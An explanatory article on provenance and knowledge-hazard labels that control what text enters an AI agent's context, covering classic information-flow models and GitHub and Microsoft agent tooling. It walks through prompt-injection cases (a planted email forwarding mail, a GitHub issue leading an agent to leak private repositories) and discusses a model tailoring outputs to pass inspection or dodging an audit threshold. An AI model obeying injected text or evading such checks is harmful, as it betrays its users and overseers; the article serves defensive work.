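# Provenance labels and knowledge-hazard labels for text entering an AI model's context

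## What does a label on text entering a model's context do?

A language model produces text by continuing the text that comes before it, which is called its context. In an ordinary chat, the context contains the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. An AI agent is a language model that can also use tools, such as a mailbox, a search engine or a payment system. Its context fills up with text that neither the developer nor the user wrote, including emails, web pages, database records and pages from a company's intranet.

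A label is a machine-readable mark on a piece of data, and fixed rules based on the mark determine where the data may go. A provenance label records where a text came from and who could have written it. A knowledge-hazard label marks a text that would give the model dangerous knowledge of how institutions, infrastructure or operations work. Both can use the same mechanisms, most of which date from military computing in the 1970s.

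### The agent loop

A model can only output text, which may include a request to call a tool, such as one that sends email. Ordinary software around the model, called the agent framework, either runs the tool or blocks the call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle. The framework adds the user's request to the context after the developer's instructions and passes the context to the model as one string. The model outputs either a final answer, which ends the cycle, or a tool call with its arguments. If the model outputs a tool call, the framework runs the tool, appends the result to the context and queries the model again with the full context.

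A tool result that arrives early can affect every later step, and it arrives in the same form as the user's instructions. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, trace prompt injection to this shared channel. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of recent project emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. An attack can also work without planted instructions. Girrens and Wang describe an invoice that lists the attacker's bank account, so an agent that pays it as the user asked sends the money to the attacker.

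Information-flow control is a defence that does not depend on the model detecting any of this. It has three steps, all of which are used in FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft.

1. **Label the data.** Each tool result gets a label when it comes back, either one for the whole result or one for each field. The developer's instructions and the user's messages normally start out as trusted and public.
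2. **Carry the labels along.** The context gets a label that combines the labels of everything in it, and whatever the model outputs inherits that label. This is deliberately crude, since nobody can yet say precisely which parts of a context shaped an output.
3. **Check before acting.** Before the framework runs a tool call, it compares the labels on the call with a policy. If the comparison fails, the call does not run.

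Even if the planted order in the email steers the model completely, the forbidden call still fails. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks. FIDES stopped every injection when its policy checks were on, but practical attacks got through when they were off.

### Confidentiality and integrity

The checks protect two different things, and each has its own founding model.

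Confidentiality concerns who may read data. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), written about computers that held military secrets, gives every file a classification and every running program a clearance, the highest classification it may read. It defines a compromise as any state in which a program has access to a file above its clearance, or to a file in a category (such as a project) for which it has no need to know. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restates the full model, which also forbids an untrusted program to write to anything classified below the program's current level. Without this second rule, a program could read a secret legitimately and then copy it somewhere public.

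Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, explains why the second rule applies to programs but not to people. An honest user with access to a secret file might open it in a text editor supplied by someone else, and the editor could secretly make a copy that its supplier can read, even though the user has done nothing wrong. A language model that has read a stranger's email is in much the same position as that editor, because it works for an honest user but someone else may have determined part of its behaviour.

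Integrity concerns how far data may be trusted to guide actions. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) starts with a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, and military logistics depend on its accuracy in a national emergency. Everybody should be able to read the database, but almost nobody should be able to change it. A single secrecy level can't express both requirements, so Biba added a separate integrity scale. Under his strict policy, a program may read only data at or above its own integrity level and change only data at or below it, the reverse of Bell and LaPadula's scheme.

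Biba also described a looser version, the low-water mark. A program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read, and from then on it can't change anything above that level. Much the same happens to an agent's context in the basic form of labelling that Costa and colleagues start from. Biba did not much like the policy, because a program could lock itself out of things it needed and only a restart would fix it. Agents have the same problem, called label creep, in which restrictive labels steadily spread until harmless operations stop working.

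Agent frameworks usually base the integrity label on a provenance label, so data is considered as trustworthy as the people who could have written it. The label shows who could have influenced the data, but not whether the data is true. A page that only the finance department can edit may be trusted even though it is two years out of date. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of record-keeping in agents, distinguishes what influenced an output from what supports it, since a tool result can change a decision without justifying it.

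### The lattice

Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave these schemes a common mathematical form. A ⊑ B means that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. This relation must be a partial order. Data may always stay at its own label. If A may flow to B and B to C, then A may flow to C, since otherwise a program could do in two steps what the rules forbid in one. If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ A, then A and B are the same label.

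The join A ⊔ B is the label for anything made out of data labelled A and data labelled B. Denning requires it to be the least upper bound, which comes to two conditions:

- A ⊑ A ⊔ B and B ⊑ A ⊔ B.
- If A ⊑ C and B ⊑ C, then A ⊔ B ⊑ C.

The first condition keeps combined data at least as restricted as each of its parts. Denning argues that if the rules let a program store a + b somewhere but forbade it to store a there, the program could get around the rule by setting b to zero and storing the sum. The second condition keeps the join from being stricter than necessary, so a reader who may see two things separately may also see them combined.

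Under one of Denning's assumptions, the join depends only on the labels of the inputs, not on the operation that combined the data. This suits language models very well, because a framework can label a model's summary of ten documents without knowing what the model did with them.

The simplest confidentiality lattice has two labels, public (L) and secret (H), with L ⊑ H. The simplest integrity lattice also has two, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. Trusted data may flow into an untrusted place, but untrusted data may not flow into a trusted one, so "untrusted" has to sit above "trusted" for permitted flows to run upward in both lattices. Biba drew the integrity lattice the other way up, but Sandhu points out that top and bottom are only conventions. With both lattices oriented the same way, a framework can use pairs of labels, with trusted public data at the bottom and untrusted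 secret data at the top.

Costa and colleagues also describe finer labels that use sets of people. A confidentiality label is the set of people who may read a text, and it is more restrictive when the set is smaller. An integrity label is the set of people who could have written the text, and it is more restrictive when the set is larger. When two texts are combined, the result is labeled with the intersection of their reader sets and the union of their writer sets.

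Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise two emails and forward the summary. Her colleague Bob wrote one to her and Carol. Dan, who works for a supplier, wrote the other to her and Bob.

| Text | Who may read it | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | everyone | Alice |
| Bob's email | Alice, Bob, Carol | Bob |
| Dan's email | Alice, Bob, Dan | Dan |
| The agent's summary | Alice, Bob | Alice, Bob, Dan |

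Carol may read Bob's email and Dan may read his own, but neither may read a summary of both emails, because it could give each of them the contents of an email they never received. While the list of permitted readers shrinks, the list of writers grows, because anyone who wrote any part of the input could have shaped the summary.

Now the agent tries to send the summary. The confidentiality check fails if the recipient is Carol but passes if it is Bob, in which case the outcome depends on the integrity check. Suppose the firm's policy treats sending mail as a consequential action that only staff may influence. Dan is among the possible writers, so the framework blocks the call. It would do this even if Dan's email contained only a delivery date, because the label records who could have interfered and the framework doesn't check whether anyone did.

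Labels that follow data as it moves don't capture what a program's decisions reveal. In Denning's example, a program sets b to zero only if a is zero, so b reveals something about a even when no assignment takes place. Similarly, someone who can see which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may infer part of what the agent read. Costa and colleagues accept this leak. Closing it would require blocking almost every tool call with publicly visible effects once the agent had read anything secret.

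### A page from the company handbook

An employee asks an AI agent in a company's finance department why a supplier has not been paid. The agent searches the intranet and finds a handbook page on who approves large payments. The page gives the amount above which a payment needs two signatures, and lists who can sign and who stands in for them during holidays.

The labels described so far would not flag this page. It is trusted because only the finance office can edit it, and every employee may read it, including the one the agent is working for. But the page would also be useful to a thief, because it shows whom to impersonate, in which weeks, and how small each part of a split payment must be to avoid needing a second signature.

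A knowledge-hazard label would mark a text because of what the text would enable the model to do. Formally, it is a confidentiality label with the model as the reader. The model has a clearance, and the label bars it from texts above that clearance.

One of the two motives for such a bar is to prevent misuse by users. A model that has never seen the approval rules is less able to help someone get around them. This motive looks rather weak for the handbook page, since the employee could open the page without the agent. It is stronger where the agent can reach documents that its user cannot, or would assemble scattered details that the user would not have found.

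The other motive is to limit what the model itself could do in the world, which applies even when every user is honest. An early form of the idea, the essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, urged safety researchers to put more work into advanced AI that contains no models of human beings, meaning no learned picture of what people prefer, approve of or do. The *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, credits the essay to Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant.

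Kumar and Garrabrant mainly argue that a system's output is harder to audit when the system knows about people. Suppose a very capable system designs a transit network for a new city, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system knows about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it also knows what people find convincing, the evidence is weaker, because the system may have tailored the design to pass inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a good psychological model of people makes it much easier to manipulate them or hide activity from them. They also worry that ordinary bugs are more likely to cause the worst failures in a system whose knowledge is about people.

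The argument applies fairly directly to the handbook page, although the essay is about people and contains little about institutions. The second signature is an audit. An agent that doesn't know about the threshold cannot deliberately keep a payment below it to avoid that audit.

Kumar and Garrabrant did not present their case as decisive, and the objections they raised also apply to labels. One is that it is hard to make a system useful while keeping it ignorant of people. An agent that isn't allowed to read the approvals page probably can't tell the employee why the payment is stuck. They also thought that if human models are a bad idea, it is best to have none at all, and that a system trained on human-generated text is more likely to acquire them than one trained in an artificial environment. Today's language models are trained on human text, so they already know that companies have approvers,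 and a label on a handbook page can withhold only the details of this company.

### Source and meaning

Software can assign some confidentiality labels as well as integrity labels, so dividing labels into these two types does not show which ones need judgement. It can label text "private repository" without reading it, because the repository's settings determine who has access. In Costa and colleagues' example, a search of a corporate database returns confidential, trusted data, and a search of the public web returns public, untrusted data, so the tool determines both the confidentiality and the integrity part of each label.

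The important difference between labels is whether they depend on the text's source or its meaning. The handbook also has a page on parking. The same office edits both pages, and the same employees read them, so every label that depends on the source is the same for both. Only a person or system that understands the text can tell that the page on approval rules would help a thief. Conversely, a former employee might describe those rules in an anonymous post on a public forum. The post is public and untrusted, unlike the handbook, but it would give a model the same information.

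Labels set by meaning are older than labels set by origin. Biba notes that the military assigned security levels according to the damage that disclosure could do to the nation, and he proposed assigning integrity levels according to the damage that sabotage could do. A person had to judge that damage for each document or database, and the computer only propagated the resulting label. Agent frameworks can assign labels without a person because they use the text's origin instead of the damage it could do. Knowledge-hazard labels are again based on potential damage.

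The mathematics doesn't help decide how to assign the labels. Bell and LaPadula proved that a system that starts secure stays secure if every new access obeys the rule and the levels don't change, but their proof takes each file's classification as given. Biba likewise said that his own policy protects data only to the extent that someone has assigned the levels properly.

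## How can a framework label text by its source without understanding it?

GitHub is a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project has a repository, which is either public or private. In a public repository, anyone with an account can open an issue (usually a bug report or a request) or submit a pull request, a proposed change to the files. Only collaborators, the people the owner has given access, can change the files directly.

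In 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner found that an attacker could use a GitHub issue to make an AI agent leak private data. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* quotes the issue, which praised the project, regretted that its author was not better known, and suggested fixing that, starting by reading the README of every repository the author had. An agent working for the author could also read the private repositories and then publish what it found. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) covers a similar attack from July 2026.

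To stop such attacks, Microsoft and GitHub have since built provenance labels into several of their tools.

### Why defences moved from the text to its source

A filter that looks for malicious text can find little to flag in this issue, because it reads like a suggestion from a fan. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, by GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes content filtering as a cat-and-mouse game in which attackers rephrase their instructions, split them across several fields or surround them with harmless text. Maintainers, the people who run a project, must also keep deciding how strict the filter should be, because a very strict one blocks so many harmless comments that the system becomes unusable.

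Other defences also have limits. A developer can tell the model to treat tool results as data and ignore any instructions in them, but according to Microsoft's documentation, this only lowers the success rate of known attacks. Removing suspicious passages loses information and needs retuning whenever attackers adapt. Monitoring finds damage without preventing it. A developer can also require a person to approve each important action, but Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of the prompts and can be tricked by attackers.

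An attacker can reword an issue until it passes a content filter, but rewording won't change its source label, which depends on whether a stranger's or a collaborator's account posted it. The drawback is that a careful bug report from a stranger gets the same label as an attack. Microsoft presents labels as a complement to the usual precautions, and GitHub Next adds them to the content filtering that coding agents already have.

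### The label functions in GitHub's server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. GitHub's server gives an agent tools for tasks such as reading files, searching issues and posting comments. It can also send a label with each result if the agent's software requests one.

The labels come from a small package, and GitHub documents each of its functions. Version 1.3.0 has 17 labelling functions, each for a particular kind of result. When an agent requests the open issues in a public repository, the server fetches them and passes the function for issue lists a single fact, that the repository is not private. The function returns "untrusted" and "public", and the server attaches both labels to the result. For a private repository, the function would return "untrusted" and "private".

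| Result | What the function takes in | Integrity | Confidentiality | GitHub's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File in a public repository | Repository visibility | Untrusted | Public | Anyone may have written it, through a pull request |
| File in a private repository | Repository visibility | Trusted | Private | Only collaborators can get changes into it |
| Issues | Repository visibility | Untrusted | Same as the repository | Attackers can control the contents |
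| Releases (published versions of the software) | Repository visibility, and whether any release is a draft | Trusted | Public if the repository is public and there are no drafts, otherwise private | Only collaborators can publish releases, and only they can see drafts |
| Team list | Nothing | Trusted | Private | GitHub maintains the list, and only the organisation's members can see it |
| Security alerts | Nothing | Untrusted | Private | Alerts quote material that attackers can influence, and only users with a security role can read them |
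| Advisory in the public database | Nothing | Untrusted | Public | Outsiders write the descriptions, and anyone can read them |
| Advisories in a repository | Repository visibility, and whether all the advisories are published | Untrusted | Public if both the repository and all the advisories are public, otherwise private | Outsiders write the descriptions, and only maintainers can see unpublished ones |

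None of the 17 functions takes the text as input. Six take no input, so they always return the same label. The other eleven take yes-or-no facts about visibility or publication, or a list of such facts when a result covers several repositories. An issue containing an attack therefore gets the same label as an issue about a spelling mistake when those facts match.

The "private" label does not list the permitted readers, and the package does not block anything itself. When the agent tries to send private data somewhere, separate enforcement software looks up on GitHub who may read the repository at that moment.

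### How the labels reach the agent

The agent framework has to receive the labels in a form it can act on. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about several prototypes, describes how to put them in a metadata field that MCP messages already have. Software that supports the labels can use them, and older software still works without them.

A label can apply to a whole message or to one part of it. In Microsoft's example, an agent's call would post the news that the company will announce a new model on Friday to a channel on Teams, a workplace chat program. The call as a whole is labeled untrusted and public, but the text of the post has its own label, which marks it as trusted and lists two people who may read it. Parts without their own label inherit one from the part that contains them.

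A server can use the same kind of metadata to tell the framework which policy to apply to a tool. The policy for posting in Teams works like this:

1. If the context is trusted, the message goes out.
2. If the context is untrusted, the policy looks up the members of the channel. The message goes out if all of them may already read the text.
3. If some of them may not, the framework asks the user and names the people who would gain access.

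Because the example call is untrusted overall, the framework has to check the channel's members. If a third member is not on the text's list, the user has to decide whether to allow the post. In a trusted context, the agent could have posted the text anyway, deliberately lowering its confidentiality label, which is called declassification. Microsoft allows declassification only in trusted contexts so that an injected instruction can't trigger it.

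Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line, implements an experimental version of the scheme. It keeps one label for the entire context, updates the label after every tool result and attaches it to every tool call. In the attack from 2025, the planted issue would make the context untrusted, and the first private file would also make it private. A policy then forbids the agent from posting publicly when the context is both untrusted and private. An agent that works only in public repositories, or only in private ones, can finish its task without asking anyone. For now, Copilot CLI enforces policies only for some of the tools on GitHub's server.

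Agent Framework, Microsoft's library for building agents, can be more precise. The developer may label each item in a tool's result separately or declare one integrity label for everything the tool returns. Without either, the result can inherit the combined label of the tool's inputs, which suits a tool that only summarises or reformats. Tools that act on the world have their own limits. In Microsoft's example, an agent follows instructions in a malicious issue and opens a file of passwords. The framework allows this but marks the file's contents private, so the agent can't post them with the comment tool, which accepts only public data. If the agent had tried to overwrite a file instead, the framework would have blocked the call, because the file-writing tool cannot run in an untrusted context.

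Many tools come without labels, so the framework needs safe assumptions about them. In its post on the prototypes, Microsoft suggests assuming that a tool's output may contain anything from its input. It also suggests labeling results from tools that reach the outside world as untrusted, and results from tools that require a login as private.

MCP also lets a tool's developer state whether the tool only reads data, whether it can destroy data, and whether it interacts with the outside world. A framework could always allow a tool that only reads from a closed system. It could allow a web search only if the search terms are public, since the terms could leak a secret. It could always require the user's approval for a destructive tool.

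These rules are sensible, but they depend on how the developer described the tool. A developer might reasonably describe a mailbox tool as closed because it opens only the user's own mailbox, even though strangers can send any text to that mailbox. The framework would then have no basis for marking the emails as untrusted.

Agent Framework's default has a different gap. It marks unlabelled tool results as untrusted and public, which Microsoft describes as secure by default. That is right for integrity, since "untrusted" is the stricter mark, but "public" is the most permissive mark for confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads the payroll, the confidentiality check will let its output go anywhere. Developers can change the default to private, though this would presumably block more calls.

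### Somebody has to write the rule

Software can apply all these rules without reading the text, but somebody had to work out each rule first. Whoever wrote the rule for security alerts had to know that an alert can quote the faulty code or the text of an advisory, and that an attacker may have written either. A simpler rule that trusts whatever GitHub's software generates would mark the alerts as trusted, just like team lists.

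Writing the rule for a user's own profile also required some knowledge of GitHub. Version 1.0.4 of GitHub's *ifc* package (2026) came out on 11 May 2026. Its only function was for profiles, and the only confidentiality value it defined was "public". By version 1.3.0 the function returned "private", because the profile that an agent receives includes the number of the user's private repositories, which other people can't see.

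GitHub Next separates assigning labels from comparing them in its design for Agentic Workflows, a system that runs agents automatically on a repository. A component called a guard contains the knowledge of a particular data source and assigns the labels. Another component compares the labels without any information about what they mean. To connect the system to Slack or a company database, somebody has to write a new guard, but the comparing component doesn't change.

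IBM Research describes a way to automate some of this work by inferring labels from an agent's source code, its configuration, and the network traffic and file changes the agent causes when it runs. This could save a lot of labelling by hand, but the method examines how tools handle data, so it would not show what a document means either.

People who write rules for the same website can also disagree. GitHub's Agentic Workflows lets a developer set the minimum trust level to merged, approved, unapproved or none. An item's level depends mainly on its author's relationship to the project. The system removes anything below the minimum before the model sees it, much as Biba's strict policy would. Copilot CLI lets the model read the text and then lowers the trust level of the context, which is closer to Biba's low-water mark policy.

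Suppose a stranger writes some code and a maintainer merges it into a public project. The MCP server marks the code as untrusted because its function takes in only the repository's visibility, and code in a public repository may have been written by a stranger. Agentic Workflows also checks whether the code was merged. It counts the merge as a review by the maintainer, so it gives the code the highest level, whoever wrote it.

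Endorsement means deliberately raising the trust level of data. It lets people apply their judgement in a scheme that otherwise ignores content. In Agentic Workflows, a maintainer can endorse an issue by adding a tag to it or, if the project turns on a further option, by reacting with a thumbs-up or a heart. The software can check who reacted but not why, so a maintainer who meant only to agree with a complaint would also clear it for the agent to read.

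People also choose the minimum level. Public repositories normally admit only approved content, but in GitHub's example of an agent that helps maintain a project, the developer lowers the minimum so that the agent can read issues from outside contributors. An agent that sorts bug reports would not be much use if it could read only reports from project members.

Microsoft and GitHub give conflicting accounts of how the same server labels issues in private repositories. In its 16 June 2026 post on the prototypes, Microsoft writes that the server labels both files and issues from private repositories as trusted. But in version 1.0.5 of GitHub's *ifc* package (2026), released on 18 May, issues were always untrusted. Version 1.3.0 has the same rule and came out before version 1.4.0, which GitHub (2026) released on 17 June.

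So Microsoft's account seems wrong about issues, though it is right about files. Microsoft may have simplified the rule or confused it with the one in Agentic Workflows, where everything in a private repository counts as approved. Its sample code for Agent Framework marks issues as untrusted whether the repository is public or private. The server had reached version 1.8.0 by September, according to the *github-mcp-server* entry in MacPorts, a catalogue of Mac software, so the rule may have changed since.

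The difference could matter a good deal when, for example, an agent reads a private issue that mentions unreleased sales figures and then tries to post them in a chat channel. Under a policy like the one for Teams, the agent can post the figures in any channel without asking if the issue is trusted, but the framework first checks who is in the channel if the issue is untrusted. GitHub's rule looks better, since employees often paste customers' messages into private issues. Under that rule, though, an agent can't freely act on a colleague's issue, even when the colleague wrote every word.

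### Copied text, stolen accounts and insiders

At best, a framework knows who put a text in the place where it found it, and that person may not be the author. If an employee copies a customer's email into a file in a private repository, GitHub's server will mark the email as trusted. It will do the same for an open-source library that strangers wrote and a company copied into its private code. The server also marks releases as trusted because collaborators publish them, but release notes often list the titles of pull requests, which outsiders may have written.

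Forwarded email has the same problem. If Bob forwards Alice a message from Dan, the supplier, and the framework takes the writer from the sender field, it will list Bob and leave out Dan. A cautious rule could treat all forwarded messages as untrusted, but Bob could also paste Dan's words into a new email, and nothing in the metadata would show it. The rule for security alerts works because its author foresaw that alerts quote other people, but nobody can foresee every place where people will paste other people's words.

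When several people have contributed to a text, the framework can label the whole text or each part separately. GitHub's server gives a list of issues one joined label. Agentic Workflows checks each item, so it can keep a maintainer's comment and remove a stranger's reply. It can't separate text more finely than GitHub records authorship, so if the maintainer's comment quotes the stranger, the quotation is kept too.

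Stolen accounts are a more serious weakness, because they give the attacker the label that the scheme was supposed to deny. GitHub Next acknowledges that if someone takes over a maintainer's account and fills a repository with malicious comments, Agentic Workflows will still mark the comments as approved. This danger is realistic, since GitHub reports that recent attacks on widely used software packages often begin with a maintainer's account.

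GitHub (2026) describes attackers using stolen credentials to add malicious workflows, which are files of commands that GitHub runs automatically. Since July, when GitHub identifies a workflow run in a public repository as potentially malicious, it holds the run until a collaborator approves it in a logged-in web session. Checking the source can't distinguish an attacker using a stolen account from the maintainer, so GitHub has gone back to looking for signs of an attack.

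An insider can write hostile text without stealing an account, and the record of who wrote it will be correct. Agentic Workflows applies no filter to private repositories unless somebody sets one up, so by default any employee who can write in a private repository could try to steer an agent that reads it. Administrators can block particular users, but they first have to know whom to block. Costa and colleagues also point out that a model can misread its instructions and make a harmful call even when all of its data is trustworthy.

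Confidentiality labels are less exposed to these problems, because GitHub itself enforces the access settings behind them.

### A public security advisory

Even if every provenance label were accurate, the labels would not identify dangerous knowledge. For example, a security advisory describes a software flaw, usually names the affected versions, and may explain how an attacker could use the flaw. GitHub keeps a public database of these advisories. The function that labels them takes no input and always returns "public" and "untrusted", whether or not the advisory explains an attack.

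Suppose the database contains two advisories. One reports that a calendar program crashes when someone enters a very long date. The other explains, step by step, how to take control of the equipment in a water treatment plant. Both have the same label, which is correct under GitHub's rules because outsiders wrote both advisories and anyone can read them.

"Untrusted" means only that the agent should not take instructions from the text. It is not a warning about the water plant. The usual checks would stop the agent from changing a protected file after reading either advisory, but not from reading the attack in full or repeating it on a public page, since the text is already public.

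A framework could hide all untrusted text from the model, as Agentic Workflows does. This would hide the attack on the water plant, but also the calendar advisory and every other advisory in the database. An agent that keeps a company's software up to date needs those advisories to find out what to fix.

A draft advisory in a project's own repository is labeled private. Once the maintainers publish it in a public repository, the label becomes public, even though the wording may not have changed and a model learns the same technique from either version.

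The list of a repository's collaborators is closer to the handbook page on payment approvals. It names everyone who can change the code directly, so an attacker could use it to choose whose account to steal. GitHub labels the list private and trusted, even when the repository is public. The label can keep an agent from posting the list in public, but it doesn't limit what the model may learn from it.

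To label the two advisories differently, GitHub would need a function that determines from the text what a reader could do with it.

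## What changes when the model is the reader to be kept from the knowledge?

The usual checks let an agent read the advisory on the water treatment plant because they run when the model tries to send something out. To limit what a model knows, the framework has to check text before it enters the context.

### From the exit to the entrance

In a typical example from Microsoft (2026), an agent can read and summarise an untrusted issue but can't post comments while the issue is in its context. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) also lets the agent read first and restricts it afterwards, but for personal records. The context label rises when the agent reads a protected record. The framework then stops text derived from the context from reaching an unauthorised person, unless a separate model judges that text unrelated to the protected records.

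A model sometimes has to read a secret to do its job. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes an agent that needs a secret key to upload software to a server. Access control can only allow or refuse the read, and refusing it would make the job impossible. The owner instead needs a rule that applies after the read, allowing the agent to send the key to that server and nowhere else.

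A knowledge hazard is different because the harm comes from what the model can do after reading the text. Suppose the finance agent reads the page on payment approvals and then splits a large payment into parts that each need only one signature. None of the payment orders contains a word from the page. They inherit the context's label, so the framework could block them, but it would also have to block every honest payment the agent tried to make after reading the page.

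The agent's reply to its user may get no check at all. Costa and colleagues treat queries to the model and replies to the user as harmless, so FIDES checks its policies only before tool calls. Costa and colleagues add that where this assumption is wrong, the framework can run the check earlier, on every step the agent is about to take. One of those steps is sending the context to the model, and that is where a limit on knowledge has to apply. The framework should admit a text x only if

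hazard(x) ⊑ clearance(model).

If there are two levels, ordinary and restricted, a model with ordinary clearance can read only ordinary texts. Labels can also be sets of topics. In the formal model of tool chains in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), each item's label and each receiver's clearance are sets, and an item may flow to a receiver only if the clearance includes everything in the label. A model cleared only for payments could then read the approvals page, but not a page that also covers the building's alarms.

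This is Bell and LaPadula's rule for reading, applied to a model instead of a program. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2012) combined this rule with the rising label that agent frameworks now use. The paper's system, LIO, is a Haskell library. A program in LIO has a current label, which rises as the program reads data, and a clearance that the label may never exceed.

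The example is software for reviewing conference papers. A user, Clarice, has a conflict of interest over one paper and should not see a review of it. Let C be the current label of the program working for Clarice, R the label of the review, O the label of the screen and K the program's clearance.

- An exit check requires C ⊔ R ⊑ O. The program can fetch the review but can't print it.
- A read check requires C ⊔ R ⊑ K. The program can't fetch the review.

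The read check applies to the whole context, but a framework can get the same result by checking each new text alone as it arrives. If the context is already within the clearance (C ⊑ K) and the new text is too (R ⊑ K), then the two together are also within it (C ⊔ R ⊑ K), by Denning's second condition for joins.

Stefan and colleagues also show why it can be safer to stop a program from fetching the review. A program that has the review can leak part of it without printing anything. For example, it can run forever if the review begins with a certain word and stop normally otherwise, so anyone who sees it hang learns something about the review. If the fetch fails, the program has no contents to leak.

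GitHub's Agentic Workflows already removes low-integrity items before the model sees them, and a hazard check would belong at the same point. Its underlying design also lets an agent read a text only if the agent's label includes all of the text's secrecy tags. GitHub Next reports that the system tracks secrecy but doesn't yet enforce it. Even if it did, somebody would still have to supply hazard tags, because the existing tags record which repository a text came from.

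### Trust and hazard are independent

An integrity filter can't do the job of a hazard check, because a text's trust level doesn't determine its hazard.

| | Low hazard | High hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | The handbook page on parking | The handbook page on payment approvals; a water company's own operating manual |
| **Untrusted** | A stranger's report of a spelling mistake | An anonymous post that describes the approval rules; an outsider's advisory on how to attack a water plant |

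An integrity filter removes the bottom row, and a hazard check removes the right-hand column. A framework that does both needs two separate marks on each text. SPA, the system built by Girrens and Wang, has the necessary structure because it records a confidentiality label and an integrity label independently for each value.

The filter would not keep the operating manual from the agent if the water company stored it in a repository where engineers review and merge every page. Merged content has the highest trust level in GitHub's scheme, so even the strictest setting admits the manual. Tightening the filter would remove the strangers' comments and leave the agent with little to read except the manual.

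Review can even increase the hazard. An engineer who corrects a valve number in a manual makes the manual more reliable for staff and more useful to a saboteur. An anonymous post on the same subject may be wrong, and a saboteur who relies on it may get caught. Among texts about the same dangerous subject, trust and hazard probably tend to rise together, although across all texts neither predicts the other well.

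A GitHub maintainer could improvise a hazard label by adding a tag that lowers the integrity of an issue or pull request to "none", which GitHub suggests for issues flagged as security-sensitive. Most agents would then not see it. But an agent that has to read everything, such as one that looks for spam, runs with the minimum integrity set to "none" and would see it anyway. The tag would also mark the item as untrusted, even though a hazardous report may be completely trustworthy.

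### Refusing the read

The simplest way to enforce a model's clearance is to keep restricted text out of its context. Two widely used products already do this, though companies use them mainly to protect secrets.

An administrator can block Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, from processing files and emails that have certain sensitivity labels. Microsoft says Copilot then doesn't access their contents but can still cite them as sources in its answer. The rule doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and it can't scan a file that a user uploads directly into a prompt.

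GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, lets administrators exclude files. In September 2026, GitHub extended this to the Copilot app and the command-line agent (*Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI*, 2026). GitHub warns that Copilot may still get information about an excluded file indirectly from the code editor, such as the definitions of terms it introduces. The exclusions also don't apply to symbolic links, which are alternative paths to a file.

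If the refusal works perfectly, the main model gets no information from the text, so every task that depends on the contents fails. The finance agent, for example, can't explain why the supplier is still waiting. The agent may also fail with no sign that anything is missing. Agentic Workflows silently removes items from the list it gives the agent, so an agent that counts open complaints will report the wrong number.

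A read check also has to work the first time. In January 2026 Microsoft found a bug that let Copilot Chat summarise confidential emails in users' Sent and Draft folders, despite labels and policies meant to keep it from reading them. TechRadar reports that a fix followed in February. After a mistake like this, an exit check can still stop a secret from leaving if the text kept its label, but a later check can't keep the model from knowledge that is already in its context. The framework could clear the context, but that would also erase the rest of the agent's work.

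### Allowing the read and removing tools

A second approach lets the model read the text, then takes away the tools that would make the knowledge dangerous. This is the usual exit check with a different list of forbidden actions. Just as the comment tool in Microsoft's example accepts only public data, the payment tool could run only when the context contains no restricted knowledge of payment controls. The finance agent could then read the approvals page and explain the delay, but it couldn't make a payment afterwards.

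The main model learns everything in the text. If the hazard label is meant to limit what the model itself can do, this may be acceptable as long as the framework removes the right tools. That is hard to guarantee, because an agent that can't make payments may still be able to email somebody who can. If the label is meant to prevent misuse by users, removing tools achieves little, since the model can tell the user what it read.

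If an agent loses tools after reading a hazardous text, any task that still needs one of them fails. The tests of FIDES give a rough idea of how often this might happen. Costa and colleagues ran a basic agent, which puts every tool result straight into the context, on AgentDojo's tasks without any attacks. With policy checks on, the share of tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20% in Slack, a workplace chat program. Those policies guarded mainly against untrusted text, which was everywhere in the benchmark. Hazardous texts should be rarer in most offices, so fewer tasks would probably fail, except for agents whose daily work involves such texts.

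### Hiding the text from the main model

The third approach stores the text outside the main model's context and gives the model only a variable that stands for it. The model can pass the variable to a tool, and the framework fills in the text when it runs the tool. If the model needs information about the text, it can query a quarantined model, which has no tools and can be restricted to a short answer.

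Whether the main model can work without seeing the data depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would complete it whatever the data contained. Sending the top three emails to a colleague is such a task, and the main model can do it without seeing the emails. Checking the emails for a meeting request and adding any meeting to the calendar is data-dependent, because the main model can't choose the next step until it is told at least whether there was a request.

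The differences are easiest to see with three tasks for the finance agent. In all three, if the framework removes tools, it removes both email and payments.

| Task | Refuse the read | Allow the read, remove tools | Hide the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the approvals page to a new member of the finance team | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Explain to an employee why a payment is stuck | Fails | Works | Works if the employee gets an answer from the quarantined model |
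| Find out whether a payment needs a second signature and, if so, email a request for one | Fails | Fails | Works if the main model gets a yes-or-no answer |

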